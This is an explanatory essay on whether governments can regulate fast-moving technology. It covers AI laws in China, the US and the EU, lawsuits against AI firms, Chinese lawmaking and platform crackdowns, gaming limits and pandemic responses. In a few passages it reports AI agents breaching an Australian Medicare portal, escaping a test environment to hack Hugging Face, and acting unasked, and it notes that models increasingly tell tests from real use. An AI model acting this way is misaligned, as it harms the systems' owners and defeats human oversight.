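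Effect time was very short because companies needed official clearance before offering a chatbot to the public. Baidu and several others opened theirs on 31 August. The measures also require chatbots to uphold "core socialist values", so China's quick control was partly control of political speech. China has since added to the measures, for example by requiring companies to label AI-generated material from September 2025.

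In July 2023 the White House got seven AI companies to promise to test their models for dangers before releasing them. Biden's executive order followed on 30 October. It made developers tell the government about any model trained with more than $10^{26}$ calculations and share the results of safety tests. The first reports were due within 90 days. Biden didn't need Congress because he relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term, less than 15 months after Biden signed it.

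### Why did the EU postpone part of its AI law?

The European Commission designed the AI Act around particular uses of AI. It proposed banning a few, such as scoring citizens on their behaviour, and putting strict duties on "high-risk" uses such as screening job applicants. A chatbot that people can use for almost anything did not fit this scheme well. EU governments were already working on the problem, and six days after ChatGPT's release they agreed on a draft that covered general-purpose AI. They and the European Parliament later gave general-purpose AI its own chapter in the Act.

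Slowness probably helped the EU's AI Act. The Act took 37 months to pass, compared with an EU average of 20. At the average pace, it would have passed in December 2022, most likely without its chapter on general-purpose models. It entered into force on 1 August 2024. Duties on general-purpose models applied a year later, and the Commission could fine their makers from August 2026.

The high-risk rules were also due in August 2026, but companies did not yet have the technical standards explaining how to comply. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline it has since updated, describes the delay. The Commission requested the standards from two European standards bodies in May 2023. They missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, appeared in October 2026, when the rest were still unfinished. That standard took about 41 months to produce,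 longer than the Act itself took. The boiler code was also slow, and both cases are evidence against the idea that technical experts are always faster than legislators.

Postponing the rules was much quicker. The Commission proposed changes in November 2025, and the Parliament approved them in mid-June 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026). The Council gave its final approval by the end of that month, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), about five weeks before the old deadline. Most rules for high-risk AI will now apply from December 2027, 16 months later than planned. Those for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, will follow in August 2028. The same law bans "nudifier" apps, which make fake nude pictures of real people, from 2 December 2026.

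Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that Brussels only bought itself more time and left the Act's excessive demands on high-risk systems in place. That describes the postponement fairly, whether or not the demands are excessive. The delay also hurts people who want the Act's protections, some of whom will wait more than seven years from the proposal to get them.

### What have American states and the federal government done?

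California first tried to regulate the most powerful models in February 2024, when State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047. The bill would have required developers to take safety precautions and keep the ability to shut a model down, and would have exposed them to lawsuits over serious harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, a narrower bill by Wiener, which took effect in January 2026. Lawmakers had weakened this bill too after industry lobbying, according to *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025).

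California's SB 53 makes large developers publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and report serious incidents to the state, and it protects employees who report dangers. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) explains that the law lets companies design their own safety practices because they have most of the expertise, but makes them disclose evidence that officials can check. Lawmakers can use that evidence to write better laws. This is a sensible answer to the Collingridge dilemma if the right evidence reaches the state. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with SB 53.

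The date a government adopts an AI law may be a poor measure of how quickly it regulates AI. Colorado's 2024 AI Act was one of the first broad state laws on AI, but legislators postponed it before it took effect. On 14 May 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies mainly on giving people notice. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, said the change removed many important safety and testing requirements. xAI and the US Justice Department had sued over the original law, but Colorado replaced it before any court ruled. The lawsuits may have prompted the change, although Polis already had doubts about the original law when he signed it.

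The Justice Department's suit was part of a wider attempt at federal pre-emption, the overriding of state law by federal law. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) traces the attempt from December 2025, when Trump ordered the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws. He also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome" national standard, and in July the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a statement that federal rules could displace laws like Colorado's. None of these measures was a statute, and the privacy group EPIC argues that neither the president nor the commission can cancel state law on their own.

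Congress could override state AI laws, but it has not agreed on how. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan proposed a framework that would override them for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). Their later bill, the FRONTIER Act, would stop states from placing new duties on developers to disclose risks, undergo outside audits or report incidents. In November, Trahan proposed to let stricter state laws stand. The bill was still pending in December, and the laws in California, New York and Illinois remained on the books.

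Congress did pass a narrower law, the Take It Down Act, which Trump signed in May 2025. The law makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. It gave platforms a year to set up a way for victims to get such images removed. Like Britain's ban on reproductive cloning, it dealt with conduct that few politicians wanted to defend.

The federal government has returned to asking companies that develop the most powerful models for cooperation. In June 2026 Trump changed his administration's stance and asked companies to give officials up to 30 days to assess new models before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*). Officials got no power to approve or block a release (Tech Times, 2026, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*). The White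 House finished its testing framework in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord. Each company promised to set up internal controls, hire an outside auditor to check them and form a board committee to read the results (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Trump called the accord "morally binding". The vice president praised the administration for working with companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, concludes that the United States will keep to self-regulation.

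The accord suggests that Congress may eventually turn these steps into law. Until then it has no penalties. The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme also lacked them, and outside certifiers made no clear difference in that programme. Federal policy has also weakened in one respect. In early 2024, large developers had to report their safety tests to the government, but in December 2026 reporting was voluntary.

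### What did the lawsuits change?

In August 2024, three authors led by Andrea Bartz sued Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated books, starting in 2021, and trained models on some of them. In June 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled that the training was fair use, an exception in American copyright law that allows some copying without permission. But he found that building a permanent library from pirated copies was not fair use. In July he allowed the authors to sue on behalf of everyone whose books were in two of the pirated collections, and the two sides agreed to settle within six weeks.

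The July ruling greatly increased the damages Anthropic could face. The law sets damages at $750 to $150,000 per work, with the top of the range reserved for deliberate infringement. An author of one book could therefore win at most $150,000, which Anthropic could easily afford. For the roughly 482,000 books in the settlement, damages could range from about $360 million to about $72 billion. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book, and to destroy the pirated files.

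The case took 13 months, which is fast for a dispute of this size. Anthropic had begun to change how it acquired books before the suit. According to Alsup's ruling, it grew wary of pirated books for legal reasons. In February 2024 it hired a former manager of Google's book-scanning project, and it then bought and scanned millions of printed books. Other authors had sued OpenAI and Meta in 2023, so the change was probably due in part to the threat of a similar suit.

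The settlement did less to clarify the law, because it covered only past conduct and ended the case before an appeals court could review Alsup's reasoning. Two days after his ruling on fair use, another judge in the same district criticised it and suggested that training on books without permission would often be illegal. The payment also may not deter a rich company much. *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (Kornbluh, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since gone public at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. The payment was about 0.1% of that amount.

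Character.AI, a service that lets people chat with invented characters, opened in September 2022. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with one of the characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued in October 2024, and the company announced new safety measures the same day. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of the case go ahead. She treated the app as a product that could have a defective design, and was not ready to hold that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's words.

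More families sued in the following months. Character.AI then barred under-18s from open-ended chats, and the ban took full effect on 25 November 2025, 13 months after Garcia sued. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed to settle with her and several other families, so no jury heard her case. OpenAI acted faster in a similar case, introducing parental controls about a month after the parents of a 16-year-old who had died sued it in August 2025.

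California's legislature acted at nearly the same speed. In October 2025 Newsom signed a law that requires companion chatbots to follow a procedure when a user talks of suicide and to remind minors that they are talking to a machine. It took effect in January 2026, five weeks after Character.AI's ban. The company's restriction went further, but the law also covers competitors that haven't been sued.

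Character.AI announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Investors had once valued it at more than $1 billion, according to Futurism. In early December the company reported that a buyer had won its platform at auction with a bid of over $32 million, but a court still had to approve the sale. The buyer is to continue the service without the accounts or data of users under 18. It is hard to know how much the lawsuits contributed to the bankruptcy, but anyone who sues now over past harm will have to compete with other creditors for what is left, as asbestos victims did after Johns-Manville went bankrupt.

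### Did companies and insurers respond sooner?

Anthropic published a safety policy in September 2023, before Biden's order and less than ten months after ChatGPT's release. The company promised not to train more dangerous models until it had adequate safeguards for them. OpenAI published a comparable framework that December. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts 12 companies that published or updated such a document in 2025, and notes that most efforts to manage AI risks are still voluntary.

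A company can also loosen its own rules quickly. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to stop training whenever it could not guarantee adequate safeguards in advance, partly because its competitors had made no such promise. Chemical companies had a similar reason to leave spending on safety to their rivals.

Companies have been fastest when deciding whether to release a model. In April 2026 Anthropic warned that its new Claude Mythos Preview was too good at hacking for general release. It gave the model only to selected organisations, so that they could find and repair weaknesses in their software. On the day of the warning, Representatives Trahan and Obernolte drafted a bill to require safety tests, according to *AI* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter essay that summarises New York Times reporting. Five months later Congress had not voted on the bill. Anthropic had in practice ended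 the restriction on 9 June, when it released a model of the same class to the public, with safeguards that sent some risky requests to a weaker model.

On 30 November 2026, four years after ChatGPT's release, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, the work of making a model behave as its developers intend. No incident had forced the decision. Parekh notes that OpenAI had also paused training twice since July, after its agents did things nobody had asked for.

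The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that Anthropic's six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 6% of the delay. Most of the difference is probably because Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues and the delay does not apply to its competitors. The estimate comes from a model with many uncertain assumptions, but the decision still seems much more useful for making Anthropic's next system safer than for slowing the technology.

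Insurers reacted later. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, did not offer them general exclusions for generative AI until January 2026. The Financial Times reported that some large insurers had asked regulators in 2025 to approve broader exclusions. An exclusion might make an ordinary business more careful about using AI, but it does little to restrain a developer willing to go without cover. An insurer that excludes AI claims also has no reason to send inspectors the way the boiler insurers did.

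### Do governments know when something goes wrong?

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, a model that carries out tasks on a computer by itself, breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not learn of this until September, according to Information Age. The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

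For about three months, the Australian government did not know what the agent had done, so a faster parliament or court would have made no difference. The delay was longer than the seven weeks it took an outsider to discover the false DigiNotar certificate, and it might have mattered a great deal if the agent had done serious damage.

A legal duty to report incidents should shorten this delay, but its effect depends on which incidents count. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of a controlled environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that California officials said this fell below SB 53's reporting threshold. The law's definition of a critical incident mostly requires a death, an injury or some link to a catastrophic risk. This threshold keeps officials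 from having to read about trivial faults, but it also excluded one of the most informative failures of the year. Ziosi wants California to ensure it gets enough information about serious incidents.

The European law had a different gap. It largely exempts research and testing before a product reaches the European market, so it was unclear whether it covered the Hugging Face breach, according to the reporting that Parekh summarises. Both laws are based on the assumption that most of the danger begins when a company releases a model, but agents can also escape during a test.

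Newsom responded in September 2026 by ordering state agencies to draw up new safety plans, which revived parts of the bill he had vetoed two years earlier, as CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports. The order came less than a year after he signed SB 53, which is fast for revising any technology law, although ordering plans is only the first step.

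### Has AI outpaced government?

Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" that resembles Collingridge's: AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks arrives slowly and is hard to assess. Testing only partly solves this problem. Models have become better at telling a test from real use, so a dangerous ability can go unnoticed before release.

By the report's rough measure, AI agents at the start of 2026 could reliably finish some programming tasks that would take a person about half an hour, compared with less than ten minutes a year earlier. If task length kept tripling every year, it would roughly double in eight and a half months, the time between ChatGPT's release and China's measures. It would grow about 14-fold in the 2.4 years that a large American rule takes on average, and about 30-fold in the 37 months that the EU spent on the AI Act.

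Actual progress has been faster. By December 2026 agents often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, at least 16 times as long as half an hour. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because "often" is a looser standard than "reliably", but the tasks agents can finish have clearly become longer. A rule that depends on what models can do may be out of date by the time it takes effect, though a rule against fraud or fake sexual images need not be.

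In a mid-2024 survey of experts in Europe, 81% thought it likely or very likely that AI would develop too fast for governments to keep up over the next ten years. Almost all of them thought this undesirable. The survey, reported in *Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025), was the first round of a Policy Delphi, a series of questionnaires that aims to bring out disagreements over policy. The researchers invited 203 people from universities, think tanks, industry and EU institutions, and 22 answered this round.

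That 81% is about 18 people, who chose to answer a survey about governing AI. Only two of the first-round respondents worked in industry. The result is therefore weak evidence of what experts in general believe, and it is a forecast rather than a measurement. One respondent called the slowness of law "an old argument and not universally true", and cited the GDPR and the AI Act as laws that do not depend on a particular technology.

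When Ojanen and colleagues asked respondents what would keep the AI Act useful as technology changes, the top answer was enough money and staff for enforcement, ahead of flexible definitions and the Act's sorting of uses by risk. Four-fifths opposed continuing to rely on industry to regulate itself. Events since then support their concern about enforcement. The Commission's AI safety unit has about 40 people, and the EU did not appoint its 60-member scientific panel on advanced models until June 2026, almost two years after the Act entered into force. Kornbluh puts the annual budget of the American government's AI testing centre at about $10 million, against $2.1 billion for overseeing drugs. Kornbluh is campaigning for stronger regulation and chose an unflattering comparison, but $10 million is very little for testing several companies' most advanced models.

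The New York Times concluded on 27 September 2026 that AI has opened one of the widest gaps ever between a technology and the policies meant to govern it, according to Parekh's summary. The article drew on more than 20 interviews with lawmakers, technologists and policy experts. Bills stall without a vote, countries soon forget what they agreed at summits, and many governments are waiting for the United States and China to lead. The chairman of the House committee that handles AI bills did not expect a vote until 2027.

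The Times's interviews cannot establish that the gap is among the widest ever, and the dates of adoption do not support the claim. China and the United States had their first AI rules within a year of ChatGPT's release, while American scientists took almost two years to turn their warning about recombinant DNA into guidelines. The claim is better supported if the gap is measured by the rules' effect. The NIH could enforce its guidelines by withholding research money, but no government has comparable leverage over AI companies that raise billions of dollars themselves, and the strongest American order on AI lasted 15 months.

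## Is centrally directed government faster?

A government with few checks can decide very quickly once its leaders want something done, but it doesn't always notice problems or change what people do any sooner. Most of the evidence comes from China, where almost half of new laws miss the legislature's own timetable, yet regulators finished a major case against the online retailer Alibaba in under four months.

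The argument for central direction is that an elected president may need votes in two chambers and then has to defend the result in court, while a ruler without those checks can give an order. According to *Checks and balances and institutional gridlock* (Adıgüzel 2025), would-be autocrats win more support when they present checks as obstacles to getting things done. But democracies can use central direction too, as the United States did with nuclear materials in 1946. China's record on new technology is mixed. Its generative AI measures took three months from draft to final version, but its criminal ban on implanting gene-edited embryos came 27 months after He Jiankui announced the first births.

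### Why do Chinese laws stall?

China's National People's Congress (NPC) almost never rejects a bill that Communist Party leaders have approved. At the start of each five-year term, its standing committee publishes a plan of the laws it means to work on. In *Authoritarian Gridlock?* (2018), the political scientist Rory Truex compared these plans with what the NPC later passed. According to NPC Observer, a blog about the legislature, he found that 48% of laws did not pass within the planned period and about 12% took more than ten years.

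Li (2021) explains in *The Durability of China's Lawmaking Process under Xi Jinping* that the plans sort laws into three classes. Drafts in the first class are fairly ready and should reach the legislature during the term. Officials should work quickly on drafts in the second class but submit them only when they are ready. The third class needs more study. When a law falls behind the plan, the planners may therefore simply have been too optimistic. That explanation is less convincing for the 12%, because ten years is two full terms.

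Truex's figures show that an authoritarian legislature can be slow, but they don't show that it is slower than a democratic one, because the starting points differ. The EU's average of 20 months is counted from a finished proposal, while a Chinese law can enter a plan before anyone has drafted it.

Truex blames the delays partly on division among the people who run the country. Before a bill reaches the NPC, ministries, provinces and state-owned companies comment on it, and the more powerful ones can hold it up. They have reason to care who writes the bill. NPC Observer's *Analysis of 13th NPCSC Legislative Plan Pt. 2* (2020) notes that different institutions would probably write drastically different versions of the same law.

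Suppose five ministries must all accept a draft law, and each has an 80% chance of doing so in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that all five accept it that year is $0.8^5$, or about 33%. If the top leaders make the law a priority and raise each ministry's chance to 98%, the joint chance rises to about 90%. But leaders can give this much attention to only a few laws at a time.

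Truex's other cause is a sudden shift in public attention, which can push leaders to end such a dispute. His main example is the Food Safety Law. The government proposed it in 2007, after a series of food scandals, to replace a 1995 law. Williamson and Magaloni (2020), in *Legislatures and Policy Making in Authoritarian Regimes*, quote Truex on the "infighting and territorial behavior" among the agencies responsible for food. The NPC's standing committee first reviewed the draft in December 2007, the month the dairy company Sanlu received the first complaint about its baby milk. The second review came eight months later, in August 2008.

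In September the public learned that Sanlu's milk contained melamine, an industrial chemical that made watered-down milk seem richer in protein. The contaminated milk made about 300,000 children ill and killed six babies. The committee reviewed a heavily revised draft in October, only two months after the second review, and passed the law on 28 February 2009. Truex concludes that authoritarian governments "might be more responsive than we give them credit for" (Reiss, 2023, *Rory Truex ’07 Examines China’s Authoritarian Rule*).

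The draft had already been through two reviews when the scandal broke, so public anger can have sped up only the last few months. Yang and colleagues offer some indirect support for Truex's explanation. They compared 133 bills with the laws the NPC passed between 2008 and 2023, and found that the text changed more when party leaders or the public paid attention and less when authority was split among many agencies. They argue that public concern about the Food Safety Law made agencies less able to protect their own interests, which made agreement easier. But they measured how much the wording changed, not how quickly the bills passed.

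The quick final review also came too late for the children. Gansu province had told the health ministry on 16 July that kidney problems were rising among babies, almost two months before the public heard about the milk.

### Three months or four years?

In March 2019 China's National People's Congress passed a Foreign Investment Law after only three months of deliberation. Li compares it with a 170-article draft that the Ministry of Commerce published in January 2015. That draft would have let most foreign investors report their plans instead of asking for approval. Approval normally took seven steps, so many central and local agencies stood to lose power. After a short public consultation, the government shelved the draft indefinitely. Li thinks competition among the agencies was the likely reason.

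The trade war with the United States changed the priorities of China's leaders. American investors had complained about barriers to entry and having to hand over their technology, and a new law offered a way to answer them. The version that passed had only 42 articles. Li warns that it left out necessary elements, which would probably cause problems with enforcement. China saved time by leaving difficult questions for later, much as Australia did with its social media ban.

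The NPC had also removed the limit on presidential terms in March 2018, so Xi Jinping's growing power might explain the speed as well as the trade war does. Li argues that the lawmaking process had not changed, but accepts that Xi may have gained more influence over which laws came first. Two drafts are too few to separate the explanations. The three months understate how long the reform took, because China replaced its old investment laws just under 50 months after publishing the first draft.

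Legislatures also slow down lawmaking in authoritarian countries other than China. Williamson and Magaloni studied authoritarian countries with a working legislature between 1946 and 2010. In more than 80% of the years they covered, a law needed the legislature's vote, and governments nearly always respected this requirement. A vote gives rival officials time to discover and amend bills that threaten them. In Russia, for example, the government rejected a bill on tax crimes, but President Putin then sent it to parliament himself. Other officials slowed the bill down and changed it before it eventually passed.

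### What do statutes leave out?

Chinese officials can often act without a statute. *When Do Chinese Subnational Governments Make Law?* (Cui and Wan, 2019) found that leaders in 31 provinces and 49 cities issued few formal regulations compared with informal directives from 2000 to 2015. A directive does not have the force of law, but officials generally carry it out, and courts rarely reject one unless it plainly conflicts with a law. American agencies can also issue guidance quickly, but a company that ignores it has a better chance of winning in court than one in China.

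Truex's count therefore misses the Chinese government's fastest way of acting. Xue and Zhao (2018), in *Truncated Decision Making and Deliberative Implementation*, argue that the government deals with serious problems by shortening the decision process and deliberating more while it carries out the policy. If they are right, some of the time saved in making the decision is added to effect time.

Directives cannot always replace legislation. China's road traffic law still assumes that a car has a human driver, who must hold a licence and collects penalty points for offences. The National People's Congress had an amendment in its 2025 legislative plan but carried it over to 2026, partly because self-driving technology keeps developing, according to ADVANT Nctm's *National People’s Congress 2026 Legislative Work Plan*. Shenzhen introduced its own rules for self-driving cars in 2022, so companies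 there did not have to wait for the national law.

### Five years of tolerance, then a crackdown

In 2015 the retailer JD.com complained to China's competition authority that its rival Alibaba was making merchants choose between the two platforms. The authority did not open a formal antitrust investigation until December 2020. It used milder laws instead, with fines so low that companies paid them and continued the practice.

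*Agility Over Stability* (Zhang, 2022) attributes both the long wait and the sudden action to China's top-down system of power. The top leaders have great authority but little specialist knowledge, so they leave most regulation to agencies. Agency officials depend on their superiors for their careers, which gives them a reason not to obstruct whatever the leaders currently favour. In the 2010s, that was growth in the technology industry. Companies lobbied to keep that priority in place, while censorship muted complaints from customers and workers, so the leaders learned of problems late.

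Once the leaders call for action, the same incentives favor action. Agencies compete to show loyalty and extend their powers, and courts do little to restrain them. Companies seldom sue, and Alibaba publicly thanked the regulators after they fined it.

The turning point was a speech by Jack Ma, Alibaba's founder, when Alibaba's financial affiliate, Ant Group, was about to hold the largest initial share sale in history. Ma accused Chinese banks of thinking like pawn shops, which reportedly infuriated senior leaders.

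| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2020 | Government work report still recommends a "cautious and tolerant" approach to platforms |
| 24 October 2020 | Ma's speech |
| 3 November 2020 | Shanghai's stock exchange halts Ant's share sale, two days before it was due |
| 24 December 2020 | Competition authority announces its investigation of Alibaba |
| 10 April 2021 | Alibaba receives a fine of almost $2.8 billion |
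| 2 July 2021 | Internet regulator investigates the ride-hailing company Didi, two days after it listed in New York |
| April 2022 | Party leaders promise to support the platform economy |
| July 2022 | Didi receives a fine of about $1.2 billion |
| January 2023 | Didi may register new users again |

The Alibaba investigation took three and a half months, compared with 79 months for the European Commission's Google Shopping case. But the decision came more than five years after JD.com's complaint, which is much closer to the European figure. Alibaba also accepted its fine instead of fighting it for years as Google did. That saved time but meant no court examined whether the regulators were right.

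Lending websites had gone through a similar cycle. Their number grew from 50 in 2011 to 2,595 in 2015, when one of the largest, Ezubao, turned out to be a fraud that had cost 900,000 people almost 50 billion yuan. Victims protested in 34 cities. By late 2020 regulators had shut down nearly the whole industry.

Zhang's explanation of the delay is persuasive for many agencies but less so for Ant. By her own account, the central bank had been drafting tighter rules for financial technology companies since 2018, because it would have to rescue any banks that failed. Meanwhile, another regulator rushed Ant's share sale through to boost a new Chinese stock market. Part of the state had recognised the danger, and the leaders may have preferred growth, which a better flow of information would not have changed.

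The campaign may also not have achieved much. Zhang told The Wire China in 2024 that competition between the platforms had hardly changed, although Alibaba and Didi had lost a little market share. Investment had fallen sharply, and new data rules were hardest on small firms. The campaign did have some direct effects. For example, Tencent's music business had to give up exclusive deals with record companies, and the head of the competition authority said in December 2021 that it was already curbing the practice JD.com had complained about.

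The crackdown also made later regulation harder. In December 2023 the games regulator published draft rules on spending in online games, and Tencent's shares fell about 12% in a day. The regulator later removed the draft from its website. Zhang said lawyers had already seen earlier drafts, so the rules should not have been a great surprise, but investors now read any new rule as the start of another campaign.

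China has since tightened its control of platforms again, this time more gradually. *Tightening the Rule Book to Make China's Internet Platforms Fairer* (Guan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes a new round that began in late 2024 and put more weight on setting rules and making algorithms transparent. Authorities later issued a list of 49 forbidden practices and tested it on hotel and restaurant platforms, according to Caixin Global's *To Save Its Economy, China Must Put an End to Self-Defeating Competition* (2026). Testing a written list in two industries is quite unlike the events of 2020, so the swings Zhang describes may not be inevitable.

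### Did China's gaming limits work?

From 1 November 2019, Chinese companies had to limit players under 18 to an hour and a half of online games a day, or three hours on public holidays, and block them between 10 pm and 8 am. On 30 August 2021 the government announced that minors could play only between 8 pm and 9 pm on Fridays, weekends and public holidays. This rule took effect two days later, while Australia's social media ban gave companies about a year to prepare.

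Zendle, Flick and colleagues (2023), in *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming in one segment*, tested whether the 2019 limit changed how much people played. They used records from Unity, a company whose software many developers use to build games. The records covered 7 billion hours of play on about 2.4 billion accounts in mainland China, from 11 weeks before the limit to 11 weeks after it. They counted play on an account as heavy in any week when it exceeded four hours a day on six days.

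The share of heavy players rose slightly, from 0.77% to 0.88%. The odds of heavy play were 1.14 times as high as before, well below the doubling that Zendle and colleagues had decided in advance to treat as important. Many other countries had similar or larger rises in the same weeks, so the limit probably did not cause the increase. A separate analysis of 10,000 accounts that played in all 22 weeks also found no reduction. The share of heavy players rose again after the stricter limit in 2021, from 0.44% to 0.59%.

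The study's weakness is that its records do not give players' ages. Tencent, China's largest games company, reported in 2020 that minors accounted for only 6.4% of the time people spent on its games in China. If minors made up the same share of the heavy players in Unity's records, and the 2019 limit had stopped every one of them, the overall share would have fallen only from 0.77% to about 0.72%. Ordinary changes among adults could easily hide a drop that small. Minors' share may have been higher before the limit, but it would have had to be far higher for even a completely effective limit to cause a drop that the study counted as important.

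Zendle and colleagues accept that adults' gaming may have hidden a fall among minors, but they still think the most likely explanation is that the policy was ineffective. Given the arithmetic, that conclusion looks too strong. Their result does rule out a large fall in heavy gaming across the whole population, but a rule about children could not realistically be expected to cause one.

There are other reasons to suspect that many children got round the limits. They could borrow an adult's account or hide their location. Unity's records also come mostly from small developers, who may lack the means to check ages and attract less official attention than Tencent, which said it had complied. Children may have switched from large companies' games to those made by small developers.

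South Korea, a democracy, had a similar experience. From 2011 to 2021 it barred children under 16 from online games after midnight, and a study based on players' own reports suggested that they did not play less. Both countries' rules depended on knowing who was playing, and a government's power to act without opposition does little to help with that.

### Were autocracies quicker in the pandemic?

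The COVID-19 pandemic gave governments of every kind the same problem within a few months, which almost never happens with a technology. China's response followed Zhang's pattern. Local officials in Wuhan ignored or suppressed doctors' warnings for weeks, largely because they feared the political consequences of bad news. Once the central leadership made the outbreak public, the country locked down very quickly and brought infections under control within months, but by then the virus had spread widely.

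Comparisons between countries provide some evidence that centrally directed governments decide faster. In 2020 Abiel Sebhatu and three colleagues examined when members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, closed schools, restricted movement and took similar measures. Strong democracies were slower to start, but they were more likely to follow their neighbours. Copying explained much of the timing, so some countries probably locked down too early or too late for their own outbreaks. Nearly all OECD members are democracies, so the study provides little evidence about countries like China.

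Carl Benedikt Frey, Chinchih Chen and Giorgio Presidente studied a much wider range of countries in the same year, using an index of the strictness of each government's measures and Google's data on people's movements. Autocracies imposed stricter lockdowns, but for measures of equal strictness, movement fell about 20% more in democracies. This is compatible with the finding about speed, which concerned when governments acted rather than how people responded. But it suggests that an early order may lose some of its advantage if people are less willing to follow it. Google's data do not cover China, where enforcement was unusually strict.

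Any such comparison also depends on when the count begins. Suppose a disease starts to spread in two countries on the same day. In one, officials hide it for 30 days and impose a lockdown 5 days after admitting it. In the other, doctors report it on day 10 and politicians argue for 15 days before imposing a lockdown. If the count begins with the first announced case, the secretive government took 5 days and the open one took 15. But the open country locked down on day 25, ten days before the other.

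The speed of pandemic orders is a poor guide to how long a technology rule should take. Most governments already had emergency powers when the pandemic began, and their first orders were short and temporary. Hospitals reported new figures every day, so leaders could see the danger growing and soon learn whether a measure had worked. A rule for a frontier technology often needs technical definitions and tests that don't exist yet, and it may have to last for years.

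The delay in Wuhan is more relevant. Engineers, like doctors, are often the first to see that something has gone wrong, and they may work for people who would rather not report it. Private companies in democracies hide failures too, as DigiNotar did after its break-in, but outsiders there are freer to publish a warning, and others can act on it without waiting for a government to admit the problem.

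## Why do some governments prefer central direction?

Governments usually justify central direction by saying that a technology is too dangerous, or too important to national power, to leave to companies and courts. Some of these arguments are strong. But leaders also benefit from central direction, because it gives them jobs and contracts to hand out, more control over information, and achievements to claim. Central direction also appeals to politicians in democracies. Since 2024, American and European officials have called for large state-led AI programmes, and two members of Congress have proposed banning the most advanced AI.

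These proposals have different purposes. A government directs development when it decides what people should build and pays or orders them to build it. It restricts development when it forbids some work or requires permission for it. The Atomic Energy Commission did both. A reason for one may not be a reason for the other. For example, a government that fears losing a race has a reason to fund a technology, and perhaps a reason not to restrict it at all.

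### Bradford's three models

Bradford's 2023 book *Digital Empires* sorts the digital policies of the United States, China and the European Union into three models. The American model is market-driven, based on trust in companies to innovate and the view that government intervention threatens both growth and free speech. China's model is state-driven, and its government uses technology to make the country more powerful and keep the Communist Party in control. The European model is rights-driven. It also gives government a large role, but to protect people from both companies and the state.

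Critics blame the American model for weak privacy, the Chinese one for censorship and the European one for Europe's shortage of large technology companies. Bradford presents the models as tendencies that appear when a government must choose between competing aims, and all three governments borrow from one another. The American model also has a large exception, under which the government should step in to protect national security. Once officials regard AI as a security matter, even a market-driven government can start directing AI development without giving up its principles.

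### Fear of disorder and catastrophe

Thomas Hobbes lived through the English civil war and feared disorder so much that he favoured a ruler with absolute power. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want far milder government control of AI, but fear of catastrophe is also a large part of their case. Sanders has said that AI could cause a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl or a global pandemic, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

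Sanders and Casar's bill, unveiled on 23 September 2026, would permanently ban superintelligence. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of the bill, defines superintelligence as any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The definition also covers any system able to plan and carry out "the disempowerment of humanity".

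The bill would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Companies would then have to submit plans before developing an advanced system and get approval before releasing it. Some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison, Cappelletti (2026) reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. Several employees of leading AI companies support the bill. If the new department took the 2.4 years that Public Citizen found for large federal rules, the temporary pause would last at least that long, plus the time needed to set up the department.

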